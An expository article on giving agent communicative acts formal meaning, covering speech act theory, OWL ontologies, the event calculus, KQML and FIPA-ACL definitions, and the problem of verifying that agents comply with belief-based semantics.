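# Ontology-based semantics for agent communicative acts and their use in comparing and verifying protocols

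## Speech acts, ontologies and the event calculus

Software agents are programs that act for a person or an organisation, with some freedom in how they do it. They cooperate by exchanging messages, each of which has content and a type, such as request, inform, accept or reject. A communicative act is a message regarded as an action. An agent communication language is a fixed, shared set of message types and fields with stated meanings; KQML and FIPA-ACL are the best-known examples. A protocol adds rules on which communicative acts may follow which in a conversation. Ontology-based semantics is one way to give these acts a formal meaning. Designers place each message type in an ontology, a formal vocabulary from which a program can draw conclusions, and write axioms stating what becomes true once an agent sends a message of that type.

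When systems built by different people have to communicate, somebody has to decide whether different exchanges of messages mean the same thing. For example, one weather station might answer a request for the temperature with an acceptance and then send the reading in a separate message, while a station from another supplier combines the acceptance and the reading in a single message with its own type. A client written for one station will probably stall on the other, even though a person reading both logs would say that the same thing had happened both times.

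Berges, Bermúdez and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism for Discovering Semantic Relationships among Agent Communication Protocols*, want a program to determine how protocols are related. They argue that administrators should pick protocols from repositories of standards and adapt them, and they reject a single universal protocol. Two protocols designed for the same goal will therefore often differ in structure. Comparing names does not help much, since two suppliers can use the same word for different acts or different words for the same act. The program needs a description of what kind of action each message is, and a way to compute what is true at the end of a whole conversation.

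### Speaking as acting

The idea of treating messages as actions comes from philosophy. In *How to Do Things with Words*, Austin (1962) argued against the assumption that a statement's purpose is always to describe something, truly or falsely. His early examples include "I name this ship the Queen Elizabeth" and "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow". These look like statements but are neither true nor false. A person who utters one in the right circumstances is naming the ship or making the bet, not reporting it. Austin called such utterances performatives.

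Whether words perform an act depends on the circumstances. Only the person appointed to name the ship can name it, and there is generally no bet until somebody takes it, so betting is already a two-message protocol. Austin also denied that the spoken words merely report an inward act. Someone who promises without intending to keep the promise has still promised, in bad faith. Designers of agent languages later split over this point, some basing the meaning of a message on the sender's private beliefs and others on public commitments.

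Austin first treated performatives as a separate class, but by the end of the lectures he held that "stating is performing an act" too, so informing is as much an action as promising. He replaced the old contrast with a distinction between three acts that a speaker performs at once. The locutionary act is uttering words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as warning, ordering or asking. A hearer can understand the sentence "It is going to charge" and still wonder whether it was a warning. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by uttering the words, such as persuading or alarming somebody.

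For software, the useful distinction is between illocutionary and perlocutionary acts. Austin counted a speaker's being bound by a promise as a conventional effect, part of the illocutionary act, whereas a hearer's being convinced is a real, perlocutionary consequence that may or may not follow. A designer can specify conventional effects but cannot guarantee that the receiver of a request will comply.

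Illocutionary force is what the sender does in sending a message, as distinct from the message's content. John Searle, the American philosopher who systematised Austin's work, wrote a speech act as F(p), where F is the force and p is the propositional content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* shows one proposition, that the door is shut, under three forces: "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut". Force does not determine content either, since knowing only that somebody has made a promise is not enough to work out what they promised.

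F(p) is a simplification. Many linguists now represent the content of a question as the set of propositions that could completely answer it, and on one approach a command expresses a property that goes onto the hearer's to-do list if the hearer accepts the command. Berges and colleagues keep the F(p) scheme but allow for different kinds of content as well as different kinds of force. The scheme arguably suits software better than talk, because a human hearer must infer the force from tone and context, while an agent's message usually states it in a separate field. The field doesn't guarantee that sender and receiver attach the same meaning to the label.

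Searle also sorted illocutionary acts into five classes, which agent researchers adopted. Assertives put something forward as true. Directives are attempts to get the receiver to do something. They include questions, which are attempts to get an answer. Commissives, such as promises, commit the sender to a course of action. Expressives, such as thanks and apologies, convey an attitude. Declaratives (Searle's word was "declarations") bring about the state of affairs they describe, as when a chair declares a meeting open. Austin's five classes were different, although Berges and colleagues credit this list to him.

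### Classes that a program can compare

Five classes are too coarse to determine whether one supplier's message type matches another's. Designers need many narrower classes, defined precisely enough for a program to work out how the classes relate.

*Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* (Gruber, 1993) defines an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". Gruber uses "conceptualization" to mean the objects and relations assumed to exist in an area of interest. The specification consists of names for classes, relations and functions, a plain-language explanation of each, and formal axioms that limit their interpretation. An agent commits to the ontology if its observable actions are consistent with these definitions. Agents that share an ontology need not have the same knowledge, and an agent may be unable to answer many questions that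 the vocabulary can express.

Gruber expected ontologies to cover message content and left message types to agent communication languages. Berges and colleagues put the message types into an ontology, using the same methods as for any other subject.

A class definition lists conditions on the properties of its members. Gruber's own example is the physical quantity, such as 3 metres. In his first draft a quantity was anything with a floating-point number as its magnitude and one of seven standard units as its unit. He then rejected the draft, because floating point is a fact about computers and not about lengths, and because a closed list of units shuts out everybody who measures in something else. The revised definition asks only for a magnitude and a unit of measure. In the notation of description logic, the family of logics behind much ontology work, it comes out roughly like this, with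 a narrower class for lengths added for illustration:

```
PhysicalQuantity ≡ =1 hasMagnitude ⊓ ∀hasMagnitude.Magnitude
                   ⊓ =1 hasUnit ⊓ ∀hasUnit.UnitOfMeasure

Length           ≡ =1 hasMagnitude ⊓ ∀hasMagnitude.RealNumber
                   ⊓ =1 hasUnit ⊓ ∀hasUnit.LengthUnit

RealNumber ⊑ Magnitude
LengthUnit ⊑ UnitOfMeasure
```

The sign ≡ means that the two sides have the same members, ⊑ means that every member of the left side is also a member of the right, and ⊓ means "and". The expression "=1 hasUnit" requires exactly one unit, and "∀hasUnit.LengthUnit" requires any unit present to be a unit of length.

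The axioms do not state that a length is a physical quantity, but a reasoner, a program that derives what follows from such axioms, can infer this by searching for a counterexample. Suppose that some q is a Length but not a PhysicalQuantity. Because q is a Length, it has exactly one magnitude, which is a real number, and exactly one unit, which is a unit of length. For q not to be a PhysicalQuantity, it would have to lack a magnitude or unit, have more than one of either, or have a magnitude that is not a Magnitude or a unit that is not a UnitOfMeasure. The definition of Length rules out the first two cases, and the last two axioms rule out the others. No counterexample can exist, so Length ⊑ PhysicalQuantity. This relation, in which every member of one class must also be a member of another, is called subsumption.

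The inference depends on the ≡ in the definition of PhysicalQuantity. Gruber called a definition complete if it gives necessary and sufficient conditions, and preferred complete definitions where a designer can supply them. If the definition used ⊑ instead, a physical quantity would still need one magnitude and one unit, but having them would not be enough to make something a physical quantity. The reasoner could then no longer classify lengths as physical quantities. This mistake is easy to make in an ontology of message types and hard to notice, because the reasoner finds no relation but reports no error.

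For writing ontologies, Gruber (2007), in *Ontology*, pointed to the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Ontology Language (OWL), which has several variants that differ in expressive power. Work on communicative acts mostly uses OWL DL, the variant based on description logic. Reasoning in OWL DL is decidable, so a reasoner can in principle determine in finite time whether one class subsumes another.

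### What holds after what has happened

Subsumption can express that a length is always a physical quantity, but it cannot represent change over time, such as a booking that exists on Tuesday and may no longer exist on Wednesday. Berges and colleagues therefore describe the structure of communicative acts in OWL DL and their effects in the event calculus.

The event calculus is a logic for deriving which facts hold at which times from the events that have happened. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced it in 1986, with database applications in mind. A fluent is a fact that can become true or false over time. Four predicates do most of the work:

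- Happens(a, t): event a occurs at time t.
- Initiates(a, f, t): fluent f starts to hold after event a at time t.
- Terminates(a, f, t): fluent f ceases to hold after event a at time t.
- HoldsAt(f, t): fluent f holds at time t.

Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, ties them together with three axioms. One covers fluents that hold from the very beginning. The other two are these:

```
HoldsAt(f, t)  ← Initiates(a, f, s) ∧ Happens(a, s)
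                 ∧ s < t ∧ ¬Clipped(s, f, t)

Clipped(s, f, t)   ↔ ∃a, u [s < u < t ∧ Happens(a, u)
                            ∧ Terminates(a, f, u)]
```

In the event calculus, a fluent holds at a time if an earlier event initiated it and no event in between terminated it.

Suppose a customer books a hotel room at time 1, asks about parking at time 3 and cancels at time 5. The hotel owes a refund if there was a booking to cancel.

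```
Initiates(Book, Booked, t)
Terminates(Cancel, Booked, t)
Initiates(Cancel, RefundDue, t) ← HoldsAt(Booked, t)

Happens(Book, 1)
Happens(AskParking, 3)
Happens(Cancel, 5)
```

At time 2 the room is booked, since Book initiated the fluent and nothing has happened since. At time 4 it is still booked, because the question about parking terminated nothing. Both inequalities in the definition of Clipped are strict, so a cancellation at 5 does not count as falling before 5, and Booked still holds at 5. The condition on the refund is therefore met, and RefundDue holds from just after 5. If Booked stopped holding at the instant of cancellation, no refund would ever be due. As Shanahan points out, the period over which a fluent holds excludes the time of the event that starts it and includes the time of the event that ends it.

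At time 6 the axioms no longer imply Booked. They do not imply its negation either, because this simple version has no rule for concluding that a fluent does not hold. Shanahan's full version adds corresponding axioms for this, under which a terminated fluent stays false until an event initiates it again.

The derivation for time 4 has a gap because none of the formulas rules out that asking about parking cancels the booking. A reader assumes it doesn't, but in ordinary logic whatever the axioms leave open remains possible, so the conclusion does not strictly follow. This is the frame problem, the problem of representing the effects of actions without listing everything they leave unchanged. With fifty message types and a hundred fluents, a designer might have to write close to five thousand statements about what does not change.

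Shanahan's solution is to assume that events have no effects beyond the stated ones and that no events occur beyond the recorded ones. Formally he uses circumscription, a technique that gives chosen predicates the smallest extension compatible with the axioms, and he applies it to the effects and to the record of events separately. In simple cases like this one it amounts to turning "if" into "if and only if":

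```
Terminates(a, f, t) ↔ a = Cancel ∧ f = Booked
```

Given also that Book, AskParking and Cancel are different events, the booking now survives the question about parking.

Conclusions in the event calculus are provisional. If the log turns out to have omitted a cancellation at time 2, the conclusion that the room was booked at time 4 must be withdrawn. In OWL, a new axiom can add a subsumption but cannot remove one. For agents, the practical worry is a lost or delayed message, because two agents with different records of a conversation can both reason correctly and still disagree about what holds.

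### A protocol as a transition system

Berges and colleagues define a protocol as a state transition system (S, s0, L, T, F), where S is a finite set of states, s0 is the initial state, L is a finite set of labels, T ⊆ S × L × S is the set of transitions, and F ⊆ S is the set of final states. The labels are names of classes of communicative acts. A transition (s, l, s′) means that an act of type l takes the conversation from state s to state s′.

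Their small example is a protocol called AskTime, in which agent A asks agent B for the time, B agrees to give it, and B then gives it:

```
S = {s0, s1, s2, s3}        F = {s3}
L = {TimeRequest, TimeAccept, TimeInform}
T = {(s0, TimeRequest, s1), (s1, TimeAccept, s2), (s2, TimeInform, s3)}
```

A variant in which B agrees and answers in one message has three states and two transitions. Renaming states or labels cannot turn one system into the other, so the two differ under a purely structural comparison, as the two weather stations would.

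Berges and colleagues consider only deterministic systems without cycles. In a deterministic system, the current state and the type of the next message determine the next state. Without cycles, every conversation ends after a bounded number of messages, and a program can list every branch, meaning every complete path from the initial state to a final one. Banning cycles also excludes haggling, in which two agents may trade counter-offers for as long as they like, and this is a significant limitation for commerce.

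An older complaint about transition systems is that they fix the order of messages without regard to what the messages mean. Yolum and Singh illustrate it in *Reasoning About Commitments in the Event Calculus* with NetBill, a protocol for selling encrypted software over the internet. In the standard order, the customer requests a quote, the merchant sends one, the customer accepts, the merchant delivers the encrypted goods, the customer sends a payment order, and the merchant replies with a receipt containing the decryption key. But a merchant might reasonably advertise by sending an unrequested quote, or send the goods first as a trial and wait for payment. A customer who trusts the merchant might accept without seeing a price. A system that lists only the standard order rejects all of these variants. A designer can add a transition for each variant, but must anticipate it, and can easily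 add redundant transitions or leave out necessary ones if the messages' meanings aren't specified.

Yolum and Singh instead treat each message as an event that creates or alters commitments, which are public obligations of one agent to another. They use the event calculus to derive what holds. A planner can then reason backwards from a desired final state to sequences of messages that reach it.

Berges and colleagues keep the transition system and attach fluents to its states. Each transition becomes an event whose label determines which fluents start or stop holding, and the rest carry over to the next state. Two protocols with quite different structures can then end with the same fluents, depending on what the designer chose to record. For example, a trial sale and a standard NetBill sale both end with the customer having the goods and the key and the merchant having the payment order,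 but only the standard sale includes a quote and an acceptance. If the axioms represent the quote and acceptance as fluents and nothing terminates them, the two sales end with different fluents.

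## KQML, FIPA-ACL and meanings stated as beliefs and intentions

The first standard agent communication languages defined the meaning of a message by what the sender and receiver believe, want and intend, rather than with fluents and Initiates axioms. The approach comes from planning research, in which a program chooses actions by their preconditions and effects. In 1979 Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault described speech acts in the same way. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) give Cohen and Perrault's version of a request in lecture slides: the speaker must want the action done, believe that the hearer can do it, and believe that the hearer believes this too. The only effect is that the hearer comes to believe that the speaker wants the action, whether or not the hearer then does it.

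### KQML

The Knowledge Sharing Effort was a US research programme on getting expert systems, databases and other knowledge-based programs to exchange their contents. It started around 1990 with fairly modest government funding, much of it from the defence research agency DARPA, and was active for about five years. Labrou and Finin, in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, describe how its members divided the work into three layers. The Knowledge Interchange Format (KIF) expressed propositions, Ontolingua defined their vocabulary, and the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) expressed the sender's attitude to a proposition, such as asserting it or asking about it. Gruber's decision to keep message types out of ontologies fits this division. Finin, Labrou and Mayfield (1995), in *KQML as an agent communication language*, presented KQML as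 both the programme's communication language and its protocol.

A KQML message is a bracketed list in the style of the programming language Lisp. Labrou and Finin, in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, give an example in which agent A asks agent B whether Adam and Eve were married:

```
(ask-if
  :sender      A
  :receiver    B
  :reply-with  id1
  :ontology    bible-genealogy
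  :language    prolog
  :content     "spouse(adam,eve)")
```

The first word is the message type. KQML's designers call every message type a performative, using the term more broadly than Austin did. The sender and receiver fields hold symbolic names, so another component has to look up the network addresses. The content is a sentence in Prolog, a logic programming language, and the ontology field names the vocabulary that gives `spouse` its meaning. B copies the label `id1` into the `:in-reply-to` field of its answer so that A can match the answer to the question. KQML software ignores the content except to find where it ends, so it can deliver messages in a content language it doesn't recognize, but it can't detect that a message makes no sense.

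For some years KQML's message types had only English descriptions. *Basic informative performatives*, a listing of the simplest ones, describes `tell` as indicating that the content is in the sender's "virtual knowledge base", the sentences an agent appears to store, however it actually works inside. The developers conceded on KQML's website, under *Semantics*, that the meaning of the message types was "still an open issue".

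Labrou and Finin then gave each type preconditions, postconditions and a completion condition. Their definition of `tell`, with A as sender, B as receiver and X as content, is this:

| Condition | When it should hold | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Pre(A) | Before A sends the message | `Bel(A, X)` and `Know(A, Want(B, Know(B, S)))` |
| Pre(B) | Before B processes it | `Int(B, Know(B, S))` |
| Post(A) | For A, after sending | `Know(A, Know(B, Bel(A, X)))` |
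| Post(B) | For B, after processing | `Know(B, Bel(A, X))` |
| Completion | Once the exchange has succeeded | The same formula as Post(B) |

S stands for either `Bel(B, X)` or `¬Bel(B, X)`.

Bel(A, X) means that X is true for A, or that A can prove it. Want stands for desire and Int for intention. Know applies only to the states and actions of agents, so in this notation B can know that A believes it is raining, but not that it is raining.

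Suppose B has asked weather station A whether it is raining. A may reply with a `tell` that it is raining if A believes this and knows that B wants an answer. B must also intend to find out. Once B has processed the message, B knows what A believes, and A knows that B knows this. B may still think that A is faulty and that it isn't raining. If B can't handle the message, it replies with `sorry` or `error`, and the postconditions do not take effect.

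The definition of S, which is the same in both papers, seems to contain a slip. S describes what B believes, so taken literally, B wants to discover its own opinion about the rain. In the definition of `ask-if`, the question that a `tell` normally answers, S describes the belief of the agent that receives the question. That agent sends the `tell`, so here it is A. Replacing Bel(B, X) with Bel(A, X) makes the question and the answer consistent.

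The completion condition describes the state in which the message has served its purpose. For `tell`, it is the same as Post(B), so a conversation can end there. For `ask-if`, the asker must know the answer. None of the postconditions of `ask-if` establishes this, so another message has to follow. Labrou and Finin use such comparisons to work out which sequences are permissible. A message type cannot open a conversation if an earlier message has to establish its preconditions, which rules out both `tell` and `ask-if`. Before sending `ask-if`, the asker must know that the receiver intends to process such questions, which an agent announces with an `advertise` message. The simplest sequence that produces an answer is therefore `advertise`, then `ask-if`, then `tell`.

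An agent cannot volunteer information under these rules, so the NetBill merchant who sends an unrequested quote would break them. Labrou and Finin knew this and suggested an additional message type, `proactive-tell`, whose only precondition is that the sender believes the content. This works, but a small change in who speaks first then requires a new message type.

Labrou and Finin also left belief undefined. Their framework has no axioms for Bel, so if A tells B that X is true and later that X implies Y, B cannot conclude from the definitions alone that A believes Y. They accepted this limitation deliberately, because a logic of belief would have tied KQML to one theory of how agents work, and they wanted application developers to be able to read the definitions.

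### FIPA's language and its four primitives

Companies and universities set up the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) in 1996 to write standards for agent systems. ("Physical" was there to include robots.) Telecoms firms were among its most active members, and one of them, France Télécom, had developed ARCOL, a language for a system that conversed with human users. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* submitted ARCOL for standardisation together with three protocols for cooperative reactions. FIPA (1997) announced in October that its Munich meeting had approved a first set of specifications, with the agent communication language as part 2. The later *Communicative Act Library Specification*, which FIPA (2002) made a standard in December, defines 22 communicative acts.

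A FIPA message looks much like a KQML message. In one of FIPA's examples, agent i asks agent j to deliver a box:

```
(request
  :sender      (agent-identifier :name i)
  :receiver    (set (agent-identifier :name j))
  :reply-with  order567
  :protocol    fipa-request
  :language    fipa-sl
  :content     "((action (agent-identifier :name j)
                    (deliver box017 (loc 12 19))))")
```

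The receiver is a set, so a message can go to several agents at once. The `:protocol` field names the rules of the conversation, and the content names the agent that is to act as well as the action. The content language, SL, is also the logic in which FIPA defines the acts themselves. The definitions need only a handful of its symbols:

- `B_i φ`: agent i believes φ.
- `U_i φ`: i is uncertain about φ but thinks it more likely than not.
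- `I_i φ`: i intends to bring φ about.
- `Bif_i φ`: i believes either φ or its negation. `Uif_i φ` is the same for uncertainty.
- `Done(a, φ)`: action a has just happened, and φ was true just before it. `Done(a)` drops the condition.
- `Agent(i, a)`: i is the only agent that performs a.

Each act has a feasibility precondition (FP), which must hold for the sender to perform it properly, and a rational effect (RE), which is the reason for performing it. The definition of `inform` follows.

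```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
  FP:  B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
  RE:  B_j φ
```

The expression `<i, inform(j, φ)>` stands for the action of i informing j that φ. Its precondition requires sincerity, meaning that i believes φ, and relevance, meaning that i does not believe j already has a view on φ, whether firm or tentative, for or against. Because the negation in the relevance condition stands outside `B_i` ("i believes"), i does not have to establish that j is ignorant, and a sender that has never thought about j's opinions meets the condition. The rational effect is that j believes φ.

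The other two assertive primitives cover cases that `inform` excludes:

```
<i, confirm(j, φ)>
  FP:  B_i φ ∧ B_i U_j φ
  RE:  B_j φ

<i, disconfirm(j, φ)>
  FP:  B_i ¬φ ∧ B_i (U_j φ ∨ B_j φ)
  RE:  B_j ¬φ
```

For a weather station that believes it is raining, the choice of act depends on what it believes about the client:

| What the station believes about the client | What the station may send |
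|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | `inform` that it is raining |
| The client thinks rain likely | `confirm` that it is raining |
| The client believes, or thinks it likely, that it is dry | `disconfirm` that it is dry |
| The client already believes that it is raining | None of the three |

FIPA made the preconditions mutually exclusive so that a planning agent never has to choose between two acts with the same effect. As a result, the message type depends on the sender's guess about what the receiver believes. An observer who sees only the rain and the message cannot tell whether `inform` or `confirm` was correct.

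FIPA's `inform` also has a stronger intended effect than KQML's `tell`. After a `tell`, the receiver knows what the sender believes, whereas an `inform` is meant to make the receiver believe it too. Labrou and Finin point out that an `inform` with the content `B_i φ`, "I believe φ", is close to a `tell`, but the two still differ because `tell` also requires the receiver to want the information. They conclude that exact translation between the two languages is impossible in general, although later ontologies propose equivalences between classes of acts.

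The fourth primitive is `request`:

```
<i, request(j, a)>
  FP:  FP(a)[i\j] ∧ B_i Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬B_i I_j Done(a)
  RE:  Done(a)
```

Here a is the action that i wants. The first part of the precondition, `FP(a)[i\j]`, picks out the preconditions of a that concern i's mental attitudes. There may be none if a is delivering a box, but there are some if a is itself a message. The second part is that i believes j is the one who performs a. The third is that i does not already believe that j intends to do a. The rational effect is that a gets done.

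FIPA's formal annex gives a different third part, `B_i ¬PG_j Done(a)`, although the annex supposedly adds nothing new. PG stands for a persistent goal, one that an agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal or cannot. A client that has no idea what the station is planning satisfies the version in the main text but not the one in the annex, which requires the client to believe that the station lacks the goal. Two careful programmers working from the same standard could therefore disagree about whether that client may send a request.

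The rational effects let an agent plan its messages. In FIPA's example, Harry wants to know whether it is raining because he would like to hold a barbecue, and he believes that Sally knows. He would have his answer if Sally informed him either that it is raining or that it isn't. Only she can do that, but he can request it, and the rational effect of the request is that she does one or the other. He has no view of his own about the rain and doesn't believe that she already intends to tell him, so the preconditions hold and he asks. He still cannot assume that he will get an answer, because Sally may be busy.

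### Two ways to accept and two ways to reject

Harry's question has a name in the library, `query-if`. FIPA defines it as a request to perform `inform-if`, and `inform-if` as a choice between two informs:

```
<i, query-if(j, φ)>   ≡ <i, request(j, <j, inform-if(i, φ)>)>
<j, inform-if(i, φ)>  ≡ <j, inform(i, φ)> | <j, inform(i, ¬φ)>
```

The vertical bar means that exactly one of the two happens. Because `inform-if` is a choice, j can plan it and i can request it, but j never sends a message of that type; j sends an ordinary `inform`. The preconditions of `query-if` follow from those of its parts and include `¬Bif_i φ` and `¬Uif_i φ`, so the sender must have no view on φ, not even a tentative one. This excludes exam questions, as well as a client that has a reading from one station and asks a second station to check the first.

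Most of the other acts in the library are informs with particular contents. This is where ordinary words such as "accept" and "reject" come apart. FIPA has one pair of acts for answering requests (`agree` and `refuse`) and another for answering proposals (`accept-proposal` and `reject-proposal`). The two acceptances are almost the same formula:

```
<i, agree(j, <i, act>, φ)>
    ≡ <i, inform(j, I_i Done(<i, act>, φ))>

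<i, accept-proposal(j, <j, act>, φ)>
    ≡ <i, inform(j, I_i Done(<j, act>, φ))>
```

With both `agree` and `accept-proposal`, the sender i announces an intention that an action take place once the condition φ holds. The sender will perform the action in `agree`, and the receiver will perform it in `accept-proposal`. A station that accepts a request for the temperature therefore sends `agree`, while a customer who accepts a merchant's offer sends `accept-proposal`, because the merchant will deliver. If a supplier's protocol has a single "accept" message type, a translator can't map it to FIPA's library without finding out what the message was a reply to, or at least who will act.

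The negative acts are less alike. Here a is the action in question, which is the sender's own in `refuse` and the receiver's in `reject-proposal`:

```
<i, refuse(j, a, φ)>
    ≡ <i, disconfirm(j, Feasible(a))> ;
      <i, inform(j, φ ∧ ¬Done(a) ∧ ¬I_i Done(a))>

<i, reject-proposal(j, a, φ, ψ)>
    ≡ <i, inform(j, ¬I_i Done(a, φ) ∧ ψ)>
```

To reject a proposal, the sender states that it does not intend the receiver to perform the action on the proposed terms, and gives a reason ψ. To refuse a request, the sender first denies that the action is feasible, then states that it has not done it and does not intend to, giving φ as the reason. FIPA's example is an agent that won't reserve a ticket because there isn't enough money in the account. An agent that could do what it was asked but would rather not cannot sincerely send `refuse`, because the precondition includes a belief that the action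 is infeasible. Programmers presumably use `refuse` in such cases anyway. Neither act's formula connects the reason to the decision. FIPA acknowledges that the formal model shows only that the sender believed the reason, and leaves the reader to infer the causal link.

Proposals have a conditional form. In another of FIPA's examples, an agent offers to sell 50 boxes of plums for $5. The content of its `propose` is roughly that the seller will intend to sell if the buyer intends it to sell at that price and the price condition holds. An `accept-proposal` expresses the buyer's intention. If both agents were sincere, the two messages together imply that the seller intends to sell, but not that it is obliged to. In FIPA's logic, an intention lasts until its owner believes that it has been achieved or is unachievable, but nothing in the messages gives the buyer a claim if the seller drops it sooner.

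### The Request protocol

FIPA also standardised protocols for common tasks. The simplest is the Request protocol, which the `:protocol` field of the box message names. In the notation of the AskTime example its main part is a small transition system:

```
S = {s0, s1, s2, s3, s4, s5}        F = {s2, s4, s5}
L = {request, refuse, agree, failure, inform}
T = {(s0, request, s1),
     (s1, refuse, s2),   (s1, agree, s3),
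     (s3, failure, s4),  (s3, inform, s5)}
```

The initiator, i, sends the participant, j, a request to deliver box017. If j refuses, the conversation ends, and i may believe that delivery is infeasible for j. In FIPA's example, j agrees and puts `(priority order567 low)` in the condition slot. Read strictly, this means that the order must have low priority before the delivery can happen. But FIPA evidently intends it as a remark about when to expect the box, and describes the slot as a place for qualifiers of any sort.

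If all has gone well, i believes at s3 that j intends to deliver the box. Then j tries. If it succeeds, it ends the protocol with an `inform` that reports that the action is done and may also give a result, such as a temperature. Otherwise it sends `failure`, another specialised `inform`, with the content that j intended the action and thought it feasible, tried to do it, has not done it and no longer intends to. So the protocol has three branches, and i ends each with different beliefs.

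The participant may leave out `agree` when the action is quick and go straight from s1 to the result. This exception nearly accounts for the difference between the two weather stations. At any point an agent may send `not-understood`, the only act that every FIPA agent has to implement. The initiator may also send `cancel`, which is a `disconfirm` of its own intention and tells j only that i no longer intends that the box be delivered. If i wants j to stop the van, it has to send a separate request, which j is free to ignore.

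An observer with a log of the messages can check a conversation against the transition system and see, for example, that j should not have sent `failure` after `refuse`. For this reason, Labrou and Finin thought agreed conversations might be more useful to developers than the semantics of single messages. They did not call this check a conformance test, and it isn't one, because an agent can send the right types of message in the right order without meaning anything by them.

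### Why nobody could check compliance from outside

Labrou and Finin explain that, to comply with FIPA's language, an agent must send a message only when the message's feasibility precondition holds. The rational effect has no bearing on compliance, because the receiver can always decline to believe or obey. Compliance therefore depends entirely on the sender's beliefs and intentions, which nobody else can see. FIPA admitted in the annex that its specification had not solved the problem of testing an implementation against the formal model, and promised further work.

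By 1998 critics were arguing that the trouble went deeper than missing tests. A standard is useful in a dispute if it shows which side broke the rules, and for that the rules have to concern something public. Opening up the program does not necessarily help either. Take a weather station whose whole program is this:

```
if voltage > 3:
    send inform(client, raining)
```

Whether the station complies with the standard depends on whether it believes that it is raining when it sends the message. If beliefs must be explicit entries in a database, the station has none, and neither do most useful programs. FIPA did not want to exclude such programs, so it allowed an agent's goals and intentions to be implicit in the ordinary code of "a simple Java or database agent". Somebody then has to decide which facts about the program count as its beliefs. If the designer declares that a voltage above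 3 is the belief that it is raining, the program complies by definition. If another engineer requires two sensors to agree before the station believes anything, the same program violates the standard every time it rains. The station behaves the same way under both definitions, so compliance depends on how the designer has documented the code.

Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, asks whether anyone can determine if a program that supposedly follows a standard actually does. A formal answer needs two formulas in the same logic, one for what the message requires of its sender and one for what is true of the program when it sends the message. The program respects the standard if the second formula always implies the first. For the station, the first formula is about belief and the second is about voltages, so the implication can't be checked without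 a rule that connects them.

FIPA's semantic language, SL, is a first-order modal logic, with quantifiers as well as operators for belief and intention. Unlike OWL DL, it is undecidable, because no algorithm can determine in every case whether one first-order formula implies another. Restricting message meanings to propositional logic, which has no quantifiers, makes implication decidable. Checking it is still co-NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. This is a much smaller problem than undecidability, since practical solvers often do well on such checks, but a propositional language can't express much of what FIPA's acts contain.

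Wooldridge designed an expressive language with a semantics that would make checking conformance "a realistic possibility". One way to make conformance checkable is to define an agent's attitudes by its possible states. Researchers on distributed systems, for instance, count a program as knowing p if p is true in every possible state of the whole system in which the program's own memory would be the same. By this definition, the station knows that it is raining if only rain can push the voltage above 3, but not if a lawn sprinkler can do it too.

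This definition is objective, but the sprinkler example shows that it can be too strict. Knowledge in this sense is always true, whereas FIPA's belief operator allows an agent to be mistaken even if it is consistent and aware of its own beliefs. A station near a sprinkler would never be entitled to report rain, even when it is pouring. The definition also requires a model of everything that can happen around the station, which a designer might have for a factory but is unlikely to have for a market full of strangers' agents.

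Another option is to write all the agents in a language that has beliefs and intentions as data structures. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming*, defined what speech-act messages mean in such a language. The program's state then determines what an agent believes, and a rule can specify how an incoming message changes those beliefs. But a common communication language was meant to let agents talk to others that had been built differently. All of these methods also need the agents' source code, which a merchant who suspects a competitor's agent of lying about its stock will not get to read.

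The definitions also assume a good deal of honesty and cooperation. At the end of a negotiation, one agent may want to restate the result, "so the price is $5". The other agent already believes that the price is $5, so under FIPA's definitions this is not a proper `inform`, `confirm` or `disconfirm`. Agents that bargain also have reasons to mislead each other. FIPA notes that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but puts such cases outside the scope of the specification. This is hard to repair because, by a general property in FIPA's annex, it is valid in the logic that once somebody has performed an act, every agent believes that the act's lasting preconditions hold, including sincerity. A receiver that reasons strictly by the logic must therefore believe that the sender believes what it sent, even if the receiver doubts that it is true.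 Elsewhere FIPA makes the receiver's belief depend on its trust in the sender's sincerity, which would be pointless if the receiver could never question that sincerity.

The same assumption affects intermediaries. KQML has brokers, which pass a question to an agent that can answer it. Labrou and Finin have the broker wrap the reply in a `forward` message so that the client does not assume the broker believes it. The ordinary version of FIPA's `proxy` act requires the intermediary to satisfy the preconditions of the message it passes on, so it has to believe a statement before relaying it. FIPA also describes a weaker version for intermediaries that do not believe the statement, in which they report only that the original sender intended to inform.

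By the end of the 1990s, programmers mostly did not rely on the formulas. Labrou and Finin report that the logics behind the definitions were often non-computable or had no efficient implementation, and that programmers were likely to follow their intuitive understanding of each message type instead. "Using KQML" had come to mean using the same conventions for parsing and transporting messages. Differences in those conventions accounted for much of the failure of supposedly compatible systems to work together, and even a perfect semantics would not have fixed this, because the semantics did not cover the conventions.

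Beliefs and intentions can still be useful for designing agents, despite the objection from verification. Harry's plan for finding out about the rain is sensible reasoning, and a designer can build an agent that reasons that way about its own messages. But meanings stated as beliefs and intentions fail as a standard between agents that don't know each other, because one agent has to trust that the other complies.

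### Public attitudes and the attitudes of roles

One reply was to keep the vocabulary of belief and intention but apply it to what agents have made public. Benoit Gaudou and colleagues did this in 2006 with a new semantics for FIPA's language. In their semantics, when a station informs a client that it is raining, the two have it on record that the station holds this view. The meaning of the message no longer depends on the station's private opinion, which may be different. Anyone who has the messages and the rules can work out the record.

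Under public attitudes, the station is at fault if it contradicts its own messages. If it tells a client at noon that it is raining, and a moment later tells the same client that it was dry at noon, the client can prove the contradiction from the log. But a station that reports rain every day while its sensor stays dry has not contradicted itself. Public attitudes therefore make consistency checkable, but they don't make sincerity any easier to check. That may be enough for a marketplace, since for Austin an insincere promise is still a promise. It clearly isn't enough for a weather service, though no semantics of messages could replace observing the weather.

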